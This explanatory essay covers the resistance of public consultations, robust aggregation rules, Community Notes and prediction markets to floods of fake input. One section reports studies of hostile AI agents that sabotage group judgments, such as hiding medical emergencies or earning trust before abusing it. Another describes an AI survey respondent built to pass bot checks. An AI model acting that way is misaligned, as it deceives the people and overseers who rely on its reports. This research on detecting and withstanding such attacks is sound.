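Suppose the agency also asks how many minutes option A would add to a typical journey, and 1,000 honest answers average 5. If the agency takes the mean, one person who writes "one billion" moves the result to about a million. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of hostile inputs that lets an attacker push a rule to any result. *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) gives the breakdown points for an attacker who adds answers to $n$ honest ones, as a flooder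 does: $1/(n+1)$ for the mean and 1/2 for the median, the middle answer.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest. According to the formula in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*, it breaks down as soon as hostile answers outnumber the answers trimmed from one end.

| Rule | Fakes that can push the result anywhere, against 1,000 honest answers |
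|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | 112 |
| Mean after trimming 25% from each end | 334 |
| Median | 1,000 |

Refusing any answer above 20 minutes would exclude the billion, but 500 fake answers of 20 would still raise the mean from 5 to 10. Fake answers also move the median. If they are very high, 500 of them raise it to a value that only a quarter of honest people exceeded, and 900 raise it to a value that only one in 20 exceeded.

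A high breakdown point guarantees only that the result stays within the range of honest answers. That doesn't help choose between A and B, because some honest people chose each. The median of a two-way vote is the majority choice, which 201 fakes can reverse. Trimming doesn't help either, because it removes the same number of votes from both sides.

Rules that resist outliers also give little weight to reports from honest people who know something unusual. If the engineer who noticed the blocked ambulance route answers 40 minutes and everyone else answers about 5, the median hardly moves.

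### Why no rule can promise more than half

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that 1/2 is the highest possible breakdown point for any rule whose result shifts when all the answers shift together. A rule that ignores the data and always says "five minutes" never breaks down, but its result is uninformative.

The limit comes from a symmetry between honest and fake answers. Suppose 1,000 honest people give answers around 5 minutes, and a flooder adds 1,000 answers around 25 with the same spread. In another town, the honest answers are around 25 and the flooder's are around 5. The agencies in both towns receive the same set of answers, so any rule that treats all inputs alike gives both the same result, which must be wrong in at least one town.

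The smaller the honest share of the data, the more false alternatives to it a flooder can create. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains that if a tenth of the data is honest, it can be one of ten widely separated clusters, any of which could be the real one.

Some floods fail even when they make up far more than half of the responses, as the 9,000 random responses did against a full count. But a reader who doesn't know what the flooder will do can't rely on that.

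### A short list with the right answer on it

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what can still be learned when most of the data is hostile. Its approach, list-decodable learning, uses an algorithm that returns a short list of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that at least one answer on the list is close to the truth.

The list can be short because the honest answers resemble one another. If at least 10% of the answers are honest, they form a cluster containing at least 10% of the data, and the data can hold at most ten separate clusters of that size. Fakes close to the honest cluster shift its average only slightly, while fakes far from it form their own clusters, each of which adds one wrong candidate to the list.

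For estimating averages, Charikar and colleagues proved that a list of roughly $1/\alpha$ candidates is enough to include one close to the true average, where $\alpha$ is the honest share. The guaranteed error of the best candidate grows as $\alpha$ falls, and by their formula it is about five times larger at 5% honest than at 50%. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) showed that a longer list can reduce this error for bell-curve data. Under its bound, halving the permitted error raises the list's length to the fourth power, so a list of 100 candidates becomes a list of 100 million.

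Someone then has to choose from the list. In semi-verified learning, the reader has a few data points known to be honest. The number of honest points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so even a long list takes few checks. If the agency's list contains ten journey times, including 5 and 25, the agency could phone a few residents chosen from its own records and see which time fits their answers.

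In the choice between A and B, though, the list contains only A and B, which the agency already knew were the options. The trusted respondents would have to settle the question alone. With 50 of them, the agency would be right about 93% of the time and could discard the other responses. A large untrusted collection is useful only if it contains much more detail than the agency could check for itself.

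### Finding good items when most raters are hostile

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied a manager who wants to find the best tenth of thousands of items, such as essays from an online course. She has as many raters as items. A share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning they agree with her on average and make independent mistakes. The others know how the reliable raters behave and may collude.

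Each rater scores a random selection of items. The manager waits until they have finished before scoring a small random sample herself, so hostile raters can't behave well only on the items she will check.

Any two raters will probably have scored none of the same items, so an algorithm can't find the reliable ones by comparing raters in pairs. Instead, it estimates which items each rater would place in the top tenth, including items the rater never saw. It looks for lists that fit the scores while limiting how much the lists vary overall. Reliable raters have nearly the same list, so each one's scores help to estimate the others' lists.

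The algorithm then compares each list with the manager's scores. It selects the best-matching raters, keeping as many as the expected number of reliable raters, and combines their lists into a final selection. A hostile rater can get into this group only with a list that does well on the manager's random sample, which usually means a list of good items. All lists are the same length, so a spammer who gives top marks to half the items gains no extra weight.

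The manager's own scores are essential when reliable raters are in the minority, because hostile raters could copy the reliable raters' scores but shuffle the items. For example, they could give essay 12 the high score that reliable raters give essay 700. Both groups would look equally consistent, so the manager couldn't tell from the ratings alone which group was right.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the method works if the number of scores per rater, $k$, and the number from the manager, $k_0$, are at least a constant times

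$$k:\ \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4} \qquad\qquad k_0:\ \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of items the manager wants and $\epsilon$ is how far their average quality may fall short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither number depends on how many items there are, so a manager with a million essays needs to read no more than one with 100,000.

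If the honest share $\alpha$ falls from 50% to 5%, each rater must give 1,000 times as many scores, because $k$ grows with the inverse cube of $\alpha$. The manager's work grows much less, since it depends on $\alpha$ only through a logarithm. With $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.1, her work rises by less than half.

These formulas are a poor guide to real workloads. If we leave out the unknown constants, the same example requires about 800,000 scores per rater when half are reliable and 800 million when 5% are. The manager needs between 5,000 and 8,000, far more than the agency's 20 checks. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably much higher than necessary, and they suggest a formula that might be provable and would lower it to about 700 scores in the first case and 6,000 in the second. The theorem therefore shows that this defence can work against a hostile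 majority, but not that a real organisation could collect enough scores to use it.

### How small can the honest minority be?

People reveal more about themselves when they answer several questions. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, calculated exactly how much this helps when every question has two possible answers. If each honest person answers $r$ randomly chosen questions and gets each one wrong with probability $p$, the honest share must be greater than

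$$\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

At or below this level, a flooder can choose its answers so that every combination is equally common, which leaves no information in the data. Above it, a fixed number of trusted answers is enough to recover almost all the others, however many questions there are.

If honest people are right 60% of the time and answer one question each, the formula gives a minimum honest share of 83%. This is the same limit as in the consultation, where 200 fakes among 1,200 responses produce a tie. The minimum falls to 16% if honest people answer ten questions each, and to 1 in 1,024 if they also never make mistakes.

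The drawback is that the number of people required grows roughly as the number of questions to the power $r$. With 100 questions and ten answers each, the method needs about $10^{20}$ people. With two answers each, it needs a more realistic 10,000, but the honest share must then exceed 25%, even if honest people are always right.

Trusted checks can also remove hostile participants. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use a trusted expert to test workers who label data. Suppose 80 of 100 workers are hostile and the other 20 are always right. If more than 80 workers agree on a label, at least one of those 20 is among them, so the label is correct. If 80 or fewer agree, the expert provides the correct label, and everyone who got it wrong is dismissed.

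Each such test removes at least 20 hostile workers. It removes the larger group if that group was wrong, or everyone outside it if the group was right, since they must then have been wrong. Four tests are therefore enough to remove all 80. The hostile workers may stop disagreeing before then, but in that case their labels are right anyway.

This works only if honest workers rarely make mistakes. When 80% of workers are hostile, Zeng and Shen's theorem requires the honest ones to be wrong less than about once in 80 labels, so it doesn't apply to respondents who are right 60% of the time. It also assumes that a dismissed worker can't come back under another name.

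### Combining experts without a trusted sample

Sometimes nobody can check anything before the decision. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) consider a panel of experts, some of whom may be hostile, like sports judges who have taken bribes. Each expert reports yes or no, and the organiser combines the reports into a probability. The hostile experts know the right answer and can see the honest experts' reports.

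Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret, which is how much its error exceeds that of an ideal judge who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest experts' mistakes are related. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. When error is the distance between the forecast and the truth, that rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports, where k is the number of hostile experts, and averages the rest.

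This holds only while the hostile share is below a threshold. If yes and no are equally likely and honest experts are right 60% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of one in six, which is again the point where the consultation ties. If honest experts are right 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 44%. Above the threshold, the organiser does best to ignore the panel and always give the same answer.

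The guarantee is weak even below the threshold, because Guo and Kong allow honest experts to share mistakes in the most damaging way. When experts are 60% accurate and none are hostile, the worst-case regret is 0.40, the same as for a single expert. It rises to 0.45 when one in ten experts is hostile, and to 0.50, no better than a coin flip, when one in six is.

The organiser also has to know how many reports to discard. Suppose ten experts in 100 are hostile and the rest are right 90% of the time. In this model, trimming ten reports from each end gives a worst-case regret of 0.11. Trimming none gives 0.19 and trimming 20 from each end gives 0.13, so overestimating the number of hostile experts is safer than underestimating it. Guo and Kong's printed formula for the regret from a wrong estimate appears to have a reversed sign, since it gives a negative regret for no trimming.

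They tested related rules on 100 image classifiers plus hostile ones that always contradicted the honest majority. A simple majority vote was right about 96% of the time, close to the 98% accuracy of a single model trained on all the data. The honest classifiers were individually accurate, so the hostile ones had trouble outvoting them. When the hostile classifiers were few and answered at random instead, plain averaging beat the rule designed for the worst case, which was too cautious.

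Later work suggests that changing the questions may help more than changing the formula. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) notes that, in the worst case, combining many forecasts is only a constant factor better than picking one at random, but shows that asking experts additional questions can greatly improve the result. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) finds that the best result depends on both which parts of their forecasts experts report and how the organiser combines them. Both papers deal with honest experts whose information overlaps. A flooder could also answer the extra questions dishonestly, although it would have to keep its answers consistent.

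### Groups of AI agents

Developers face the same problem when several AI agents answer a question together. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tested ways of combining reports from ten agents that look for cases such as medical emergencies. Hostile agents always reported a low probability so that the group would miss real cases. The table compares a trimmed mean with a method that learned how much weight to give each agent from earlier, honest data.

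| Hostile agents out of ten | Cases missed with a trimmed mean | Cases missed with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 9% |
| 1 | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 22% | 14% |
| 3 | 31% | 18% |
| 5 | 85% | 65% |

A record of past performance clearly helped, but neither method worked when half the agents were hostile. An agent could also earn trust by behaving well while the system learned the weights, then abuse it later, which this test did not cover.

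Agents that reach agreement by talking are more fragile. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of up to 16 agents running on small Qwen3 models exchanged messages to settle on a number. They had no reason to prefer one number over another, yet a single hostile agent made agreement collapse. Groups with no hostile agents also agreed less often when their instructions mentioned that some might be present. A flooder could use both effects to delay a decision.

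Fixed rules can replace some of this discussion. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) combines the agents' scores with a geometric median, which extends the median to several numbers at once. This works only if most scorers are honest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts older trimming methods and has each agent judge how far to trust the messages it receives instead of accepting the sender's stated confidence, so a hostile agent can't gain influence just by sounding certain.

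### Adding votes for the status quo

Another approach makes change harder instead of trying to identify fake voters. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) studied votes in which one option is to leave things as they are. Their rule adds imaginary votes for that option. It is meant to stop fake voters from forcing a change that most honest people oppose, while still letting honest people make a change they all want.

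If everybody votes, the rule can achieve both as long as fakes make up less than a third of all voters. Suppose there are 1,000 honest voters and 400 fakes. Adding 400 imaginary votes for the status quo cancels out the fakes if they all vote for change. If the fakes all vote against change, the honest voters can still pass it by 1,000 to 800 if they all support it. With 500 fakes and 500 imaginary votes, that vote would be tied.

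Low turnout makes this harder. Let $\sigma$ be the share of fakes and $\mu$ the share of honest people who don't vote, both out of everyone including the fakes. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule can provide both guarantees unless

$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1$$

So if half or more of all these people are honest but don't vote, no rule can provide both guarantees, even with very few fakes. If the honest people who vote are a random sample of the honest public, the condition eases to $3\sigma + \mu < 1$, which means the fakes must number less than half of the honest voters. But random turnout is an optimistic assumption, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a consultation.

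The rule also helps a flooder who profits from delay. If 600 honest people want a change and 400 don't, 200 imaginary votes for the status quo are enough to block it. An industry facing regulation would then benefit whenever the agency feared a flood, even if no one had sent one.

### What free fake identities do to the guarantees

The defences that tolerate a hostile majority depend on the honest share staying above a known minimum. A flooder who can invent participants for almost nothing can lower that share. If there are 1,000 honest responses and 9,000 fakes, adding another 990,000 fakes reduces the honest share from 10% to 0.1%. At less than a tenth of a cent per comment, this would cost under $1,000.

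The list of candidate answers could then grow from about ten to about 1,000, and Steinhardt's method would require a million times as many scores from each rater. An agency that still assumed a 10% honest share would do worse, because it would look for a cluster containing at least a tenth of the data. It could miss the honest cluster and choose the best of several fakes.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows how suddenly a defence can fail as the share of fake participants grows. In its experiment, participants jointly trained a medical model by sending in updates, and the fake participants all sent the same random numbers. The researchers scored the model from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a third of the participants were fake, the model scored 0.57 with plain averaging but 0.89 with the median, which did as well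 as it had without an attack. When half were fake, the model scored 0.50 with the median and did worse than guessing with a trimmed mean.

An agency may not notice when the share of honest reports falls. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that gives coherent, plausible answers and passes many checks meant to catch careless or automated participants. A survey company could therefore believe that nearly all its respondents were human when far fewer were.

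A voting rule could instead remove any benefit from voting more than once. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* examines rules that do this while also treating all options equally and never penalising people for taking part. With two options, such a rule can follow the voters only when they are unanimous, and must flip a coin if even one person disagrees. In the consultation, honest respondents split about 600 to 400, so their answers would have no effect on the outcome.

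This result depends on extra votes being free. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found that if each extra vote has a cost, a rule for choosing between two options can discourage multiple voting and still respond to voters' preferences. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the best such rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%. But their voters cast extra votes only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so a cost that deters an ordinary voter may not deter a company with millions at stake.

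## Do Community Notes and prediction markets resist flooding?

Most of the rules in the last section give every participant the same weight, so a flooder gains by adding fake participants. Two widely used systems weigh input differently. X displays Community Notes, its crowd-written corrections, only when people who usually disagree find them helpful. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the price depends on how much money they bet, not on how many accounts they use.

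### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then uses bridging, which means ranking items by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula that predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

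$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's quality. The last term combines the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, with the note's, $f_n$. It raises the predicted rating when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The software infers viewpoints from the ratings alone by finding the values that best fit all of them, so two people who keep disagreeing end up with opposite viewpoints. X displays a note if its quality is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

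The search also penalises large values, and the penalty is five times heavier for quality than for viewpoint. So if a difference in viewpoint can explain the ratings, the note gets little credit for quality.

Suppose raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1. They are neither lenient nor harsh, and the baseline is 0.17, as in X's data. The table shows how a note's scores change as more people from camp 1 rate it helpful.

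| Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Average rating | Quality | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful | 10 not helpful | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 100 helpful | 10 not helpful | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 helpful | 10 not helpful | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10 helpful | 10 helpful | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0 |

The 990 extra ratings raise the average rating almost to 1, but they make the note look more partisan and somewhat worse. Agreement among 20 people from both camps is enough to display a note. To get a note displayed, a flooder therefore needs accounts in both camps, which it can build up by rating other notes the way each camp does.

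### Hiding a note takes fewer accounts than displaying one

A flooder who wants confusion may have no note to promote. It only needs X to withhold good notes, which X does whenever raters don't agree that a note is helpful. Suppose eight out of ten honest raters in each camp find a note helpful, which gives it a quality of 0.55. Three fake accounts in each camp can push that below 0.4 by rating the note unhelpful. The flooder would need 12 fake accounts in each camp to get X to display a bad note that only two out of ten honest raters in each camp find helpful.

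Even random ratings can hide the good note. In this example, a note needs an average above 0.63 to be displayed, and raters who flip a coin pull the average towards 0.5. Fourteen of them in each camp would be enough to hide the good note, but no number of them could get the bad note displayed.

Truong and colleagues tested hostile raters on X's actual software, using simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The hostile raters rated bad notes honestly but marked good ones down. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the software withheld every good note and displayed only bad ones.

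To limit the influence of hostile raters, X ignores anyone whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this removed most hostile raters while they were few. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the verdicts themselves, so their ratings looked accurate.

Other simulated raters targeted only the good notes that leaned one way. They had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of these notes, and notes leaning the other way still appeared as usual. As few as 5% could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they rated.

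X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 accounts. A flooder protecting one post needs far fewer, because it only has to break agreement on that post's notes. Its accounts can rate honestly elsewhere to get past the filter. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on X, but their results come from simulated raters, so those results don't show how often anyone does this successfully.

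### How many notes appear, and how soon?

Even without an attack, most proposed notes never appear. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X displayed 8.3% of them, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures collected by Truong and colleagues. Most posts get most of their attention well before then. Some of the undisplayed notes surely deserved to stay hidden, but one study found that among misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note, 74% never displayed it.

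In September 2025, X began letting AI tools write notes, but only people could rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed this division of labour that June as a way to increase the supply of notes without letting a model decide which ones the public sees.

In an early field test, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) found that X displayed 13% of their AI's notes, compared with 18% of human-written ones, but raters rejected only 1% of the AI's notes, compared with 4% of human ones. The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the scoring rule penalises notes with few ratings. Among displayed notes, the median time to appear was 7.4 hours for the AI's and 5.9 hours for human ones.

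### Do AI-written notes overload the raters?

A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X can display it. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten, so a surge of AI-written notes could have left even more notes without enough ratings from volunteers.

The data so far suggest that AI-written notes haven't overwhelmed Community Notes raters. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, studied the largest AI writer, which X's Community Notes team runs. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes that X displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, so raters evidently had some spare capacity.

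The AI writer uses few ratings partly because it predicts which posts are worth a note. It also deletes its notes when early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings.

X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its score, which is the share of its notes that X displayed minus the share that raters rejected. A writer with a score of 10% can usually submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit drops to two a day. A flooder therefore couldn't submit thousands of bad notes through one AI account for long.

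But these limits don't apply to the posts that need correcting. If a flooder publishes 1,000 posts, each about a different invented event, AI can quickly draft a note for each, but volunteers would have to submit at least 10,000 ratings before X could display all the notes.

### Why a manipulator's losses can make a price more accurate

A prediction market relies on traders who profit from correcting wrong prices, rather than on agreement between opposing camps. A typical contract pays \$1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. If someone who wants a candidate to look strong keeps buying until the price reaches 70 cents, a trader who knows the chance is 60% can sell contracts at that price and make an average of 10 cents on each, at the manipulator's expense. The further the manipulator pushes the price from 60 cents, the more other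 traders can earn by pushing it back.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) showed in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulation can even improve accuracy. They added a manipulator to a model like Albert Kyle's from 1985, in which nobody can tell informed orders from uninformed ones. If traders know which way the manipulator tends to push the price, they allow for the average push. The unpredictable part acts as noise, which lets informed traders bet more without revealing what they know.

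Kyle's original model shows why this helps. Suppose a contract's true value typically differs from its starting price by 20 cents, and uninformed orders typically come to 1,000 contracts. A single trader who finds out the true value can expect to make \$100. If two traders find out, competition reduces the profit each can expect to \$47. If the research costs \$80, only one trader will do it, and trading will remove half of the initial uncertainty, measured as variance.

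If a manipulator doubles the noise, two informed traders can now make \$94 each, so a second one joins and trading removes two-thirds of the uncertainty. Without the second trader, the first would double her orders and the price would be as accurate as it was before the manipulation.

Prediction markets resist flooding only if somebody can find out the truth and has enough money to bet on it. Hanson is optimistic about both. In his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will get more accurate when traders know that rich interests want to manipulate it.

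### What happened when researchers moved prices

Early field evidence supported him. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them before the race. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, got a very different result on Manifold, a website where people bet with a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. In 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five or left it alone, with no bet costing more than the equivalent of \$2. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down was about ten points at first, 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days.

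Prices recovered faster where more people were trading. Within a week, markets with an above-average number of traders had reversed 33% of the push, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, although this difference could be due to chance. An effect is still plausible, because traders who have no other estimate may take the manipulated price as evidence.

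Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with real money in 110 markets, spending about \$16 per bet. Prices again moved only partway back during the six days with full data.

Most of these markets were tiny, with an average of 27 traders in the main experiment, and traders would have earned too little from undoing a \$2 push to pay for much research. The results are therefore compatible with Hanson and Oprea's model, which relies on the manipulator losing enough money to make research worthwhile.

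### When traders are few or one of them is rich

Many political markets are also small. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that fewer than 100 wallets, or trading accounts, had taken part in 80% of the markets on Polymarket, one of the largest sites. Across the platforms it examined, 87% of markets had either less than \$10,000 in bets or very few traders. The Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) reports that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the trading. This concentration makes manipulation easier but doesn't prove that it happened, because well-informed traders also tend to bet more.

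*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with one rich, biased trader. This trader shifted the price in proportion to their share of the market's money. The other traders eventually moved the price back, but they took longer if they followed the crowd or were slow to change their minds. Traders with better information but little money can therefore be right without moving the price much.

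It is also hard to tell a manipulator from a trader who knows more than the others. In 2024 a French trader bet about \$45 million on Donald Trump winning the election, which raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Many people suspected manipulation, but the trader had paid for private polls, and Trump won.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much money it would take to get a distorted price into the news. They matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles that quoted the odds, then divided the amount of money that usually accompanies a five-point move by the chance that a journalist quotes the market within a week. The estimate was between \$0.7 million and \$1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely quote the markets that are easy to move.

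That sum is small for a national campaign or a large company, but it is only a rough guide, since Ibrahim and Zaki did not observe anyone buying coverage. A manipulator would also get some of the money back, because it would still own the contracts.

### Moving a price with false news

A manipulator can also mislead traders instead of trading against them. In August 2026 an unknown group calling itself Median Strategies published at least three invented polls. One put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead of her challenger, and her campaign shared it. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, report that her price on the betting site Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the poll's release. According to The American Prospect, her price on Polymarket rose from 61 cents the day before the poll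 to a peak of 70 cents on 17 August, before the Los Angeles Times exposed the hoax. Other news may have contributed to the later rise.

Prices barely reacted to the invented polls on Wisconsin and Nevada. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how both sites got Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor badly wrong that month, but nothing suggests that the fake poll caused this mistake.

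According to NPR's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), many people first guessed that the fake poll was part of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which someone buys a contract, spreads false news and sells at a higher price. Median Strategies denied that anyone involved had placed bets. If such a scheme works, the flooder profits, whereas Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on the manipulator losing money to better-informed traders.

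Prediction market sites can add false information themselves. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) found that AI-generated news timelines on Polymarket referred to stories that did not exist.

The resulting price can mislead people who never saw the falsehood. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that voters and donors use market odds to judge how a candidate is doing. A donor who sees both a fake poll and a price that rose because of it may count them as separate evidence.

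### What if the flooder can change the result?

Traders in a prediction market have a reason to correct a false price because the contract eventually pays out on what happened. But if a manipulator controls the source that settles the contract, a trader can be right about the facts and still lose money.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found strong signs of manipulation in a Polymarket contract that paid out if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes. In some five-minute windows, unusually large orders for Bitcoin arrived on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, during the last ten seconds. When these orders went against a side that had looked at least 90% certain to win, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over two months, 821 wallets made \$8.2 million in the suspicious windows, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders.

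In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price over the final minute, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The bursts largely disappeared. Wallets that had made \$7.4 million in suspicious windows during the 79 days before the change made \$8,000 in the 79 days after it. Dai and colleagues had picked these wallets by their profits, so some had probably just been lucky and would have earned less anyway, but luck doesn't explain the drop in bursts.

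Averaging a price over a minute works when a manipulator has to keep pushing the price, but it does little for contracts that settle on a news report or a map, which can stay wrong for days. In November 2025 an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance shortly before a Polymarket contract on the town of Myrnohrad settled. Requiring several sources to agree would protect against a single bad edit, but a flooder could still plant the same false story on several websites.

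### Is agreement or money harder to fake?

Opening many fake accounts (a Sybil attack) achieves little in a prediction market, because 1,000 accounts with \$1 each move the price no more than one account with \$1,000. Extra accounts do help on Community Notes, but only if the software places them in the right camps of raters. A patient flooder with little money therefore has a better chance against Community Notes, while a rich one has a better chance against a market.

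The systems also differ when a flooder only wants to prevent a clear answer. X doesn't display a note until raters agree, so the flooder only has to delay agreement until most of the post's audience has seen it. In a market, a flooder who wants to keep the odds near 50% has to keep betting against every trader who knows better, as long as such traders exist and have money.

Neither system suits the agency's consultation on options A and B very well. Bridging needs many ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoints, but the respondents answer only once. A market needs an outcome that settles the bets, and if the agency chooses A, nobody may ever learn how B would have turned out.

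The agency could instead open a market on whether option A will add more than five minutes to a typical journey, and refund the bets if it chooses B. A flood of written responses would affect the price only if it misled the traders. But traders would need a reason to study the roads, and on a small local question the agency might have to provide the prize money itself.

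## Can fees, identity checks or provenance keep a flood out?

The agency can also try to stop fake responses before it weighs them. It can charge for each response, ask for proof that a person sent it, check where a document came from, or choose whom to hear from. A barrier that stops 9,000 random responses may not stop the 201 that would reverse the count, and any barrier can turn away honest people.

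### Postage that computers pay

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that every email carry the solution to a small mathematical puzzle. The sender's computer might take ten seconds to solve it, while the recipient's would check the answer in a hundredth of a second. One of their puzzles is to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, finding the root takes about 1,000 multiplications and checking it takes one. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer with a million addresses has to solve a million puzzles.

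"Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" (1992) proposed that a sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email. It required computing time rather than money so that a note between friends would not cost as much as a stamp. People could exempt their regular correspondents from the puzzle, and companies sending bulk mail could pay an authority with a secret shortcut for solving it.

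In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to cut spam to 1% of honest email, assuming that spammers could hijack a million computers. It would have to hold each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day, which means 346 seconds of work per message. The average computer sent about 60 honest emails a day, not counting mailing lists. But in one British internet provider's records, 1.6% of customers sent more than four times that average in a day, and up to 13% would have hit the limit during a busy hour.

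Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that the scheme could work if senders with a good record got easier puzzles. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* repeated the objection about hijacked machines, some of which would presumably have good records too.

The puzzle would be even less useful in a consultation. A spammer earns at most about a tenth of a cent per email, so a small cost can make spam unprofitable. A company that wants to influence a regulation may gain far more from each response. Laurie and Clayton put the cost of running a computer at about \$1 a day. At that rate, solving 9,000 of the 346-second puzzles would cost \$36, and solving 201 would cost 80 cents.

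### A one-dollar fee

If the agency charges one dollar per response, the 9,000 random responses cost \$9,000. A flooder who only wants to reverse the count needs 201 responses and pays \$201, which is very little for a company whose product is under review. The 1,000 honest respondents pay \$1,000 between them. If the fee keeps half of them away, their average lead falls from 200 to 100, and the flooder needs only 101 responses.

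The fee works better against sheer volume. Without it, the 990,000 AI-written responses that cut the honest share to 0.1% cost under $1,000. The fee reduces what the same money buys to about 1,000 responses, which leaves the honest share at 50%. An official who reads 50 responses chosen at random would then be right about 76% of the time, compared with about half the time without the fee.

A fee of \$1 per comment would have stopped the student who submitted 7.7 million comments on net neutrality, because they would have cost \$7.7 million. The broadband industry's campaign could still have gone ahead on a smaller scale. It would have paid three times as much per comment as it did, but its \$4.2 million would have bought about 2.8 million comments.

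### Deposits and liability

A refundable deposit could spare honest people the expense. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed that strangers put down a deposit with their first message. The recipient sets the amount, reads the message and then returns the money or keeps it. If she keeps a deposit of $\varphi$ with probability $p$, the sender pays $p\varphi$ on average, so people whose messages she welcomes pay almost nothing.

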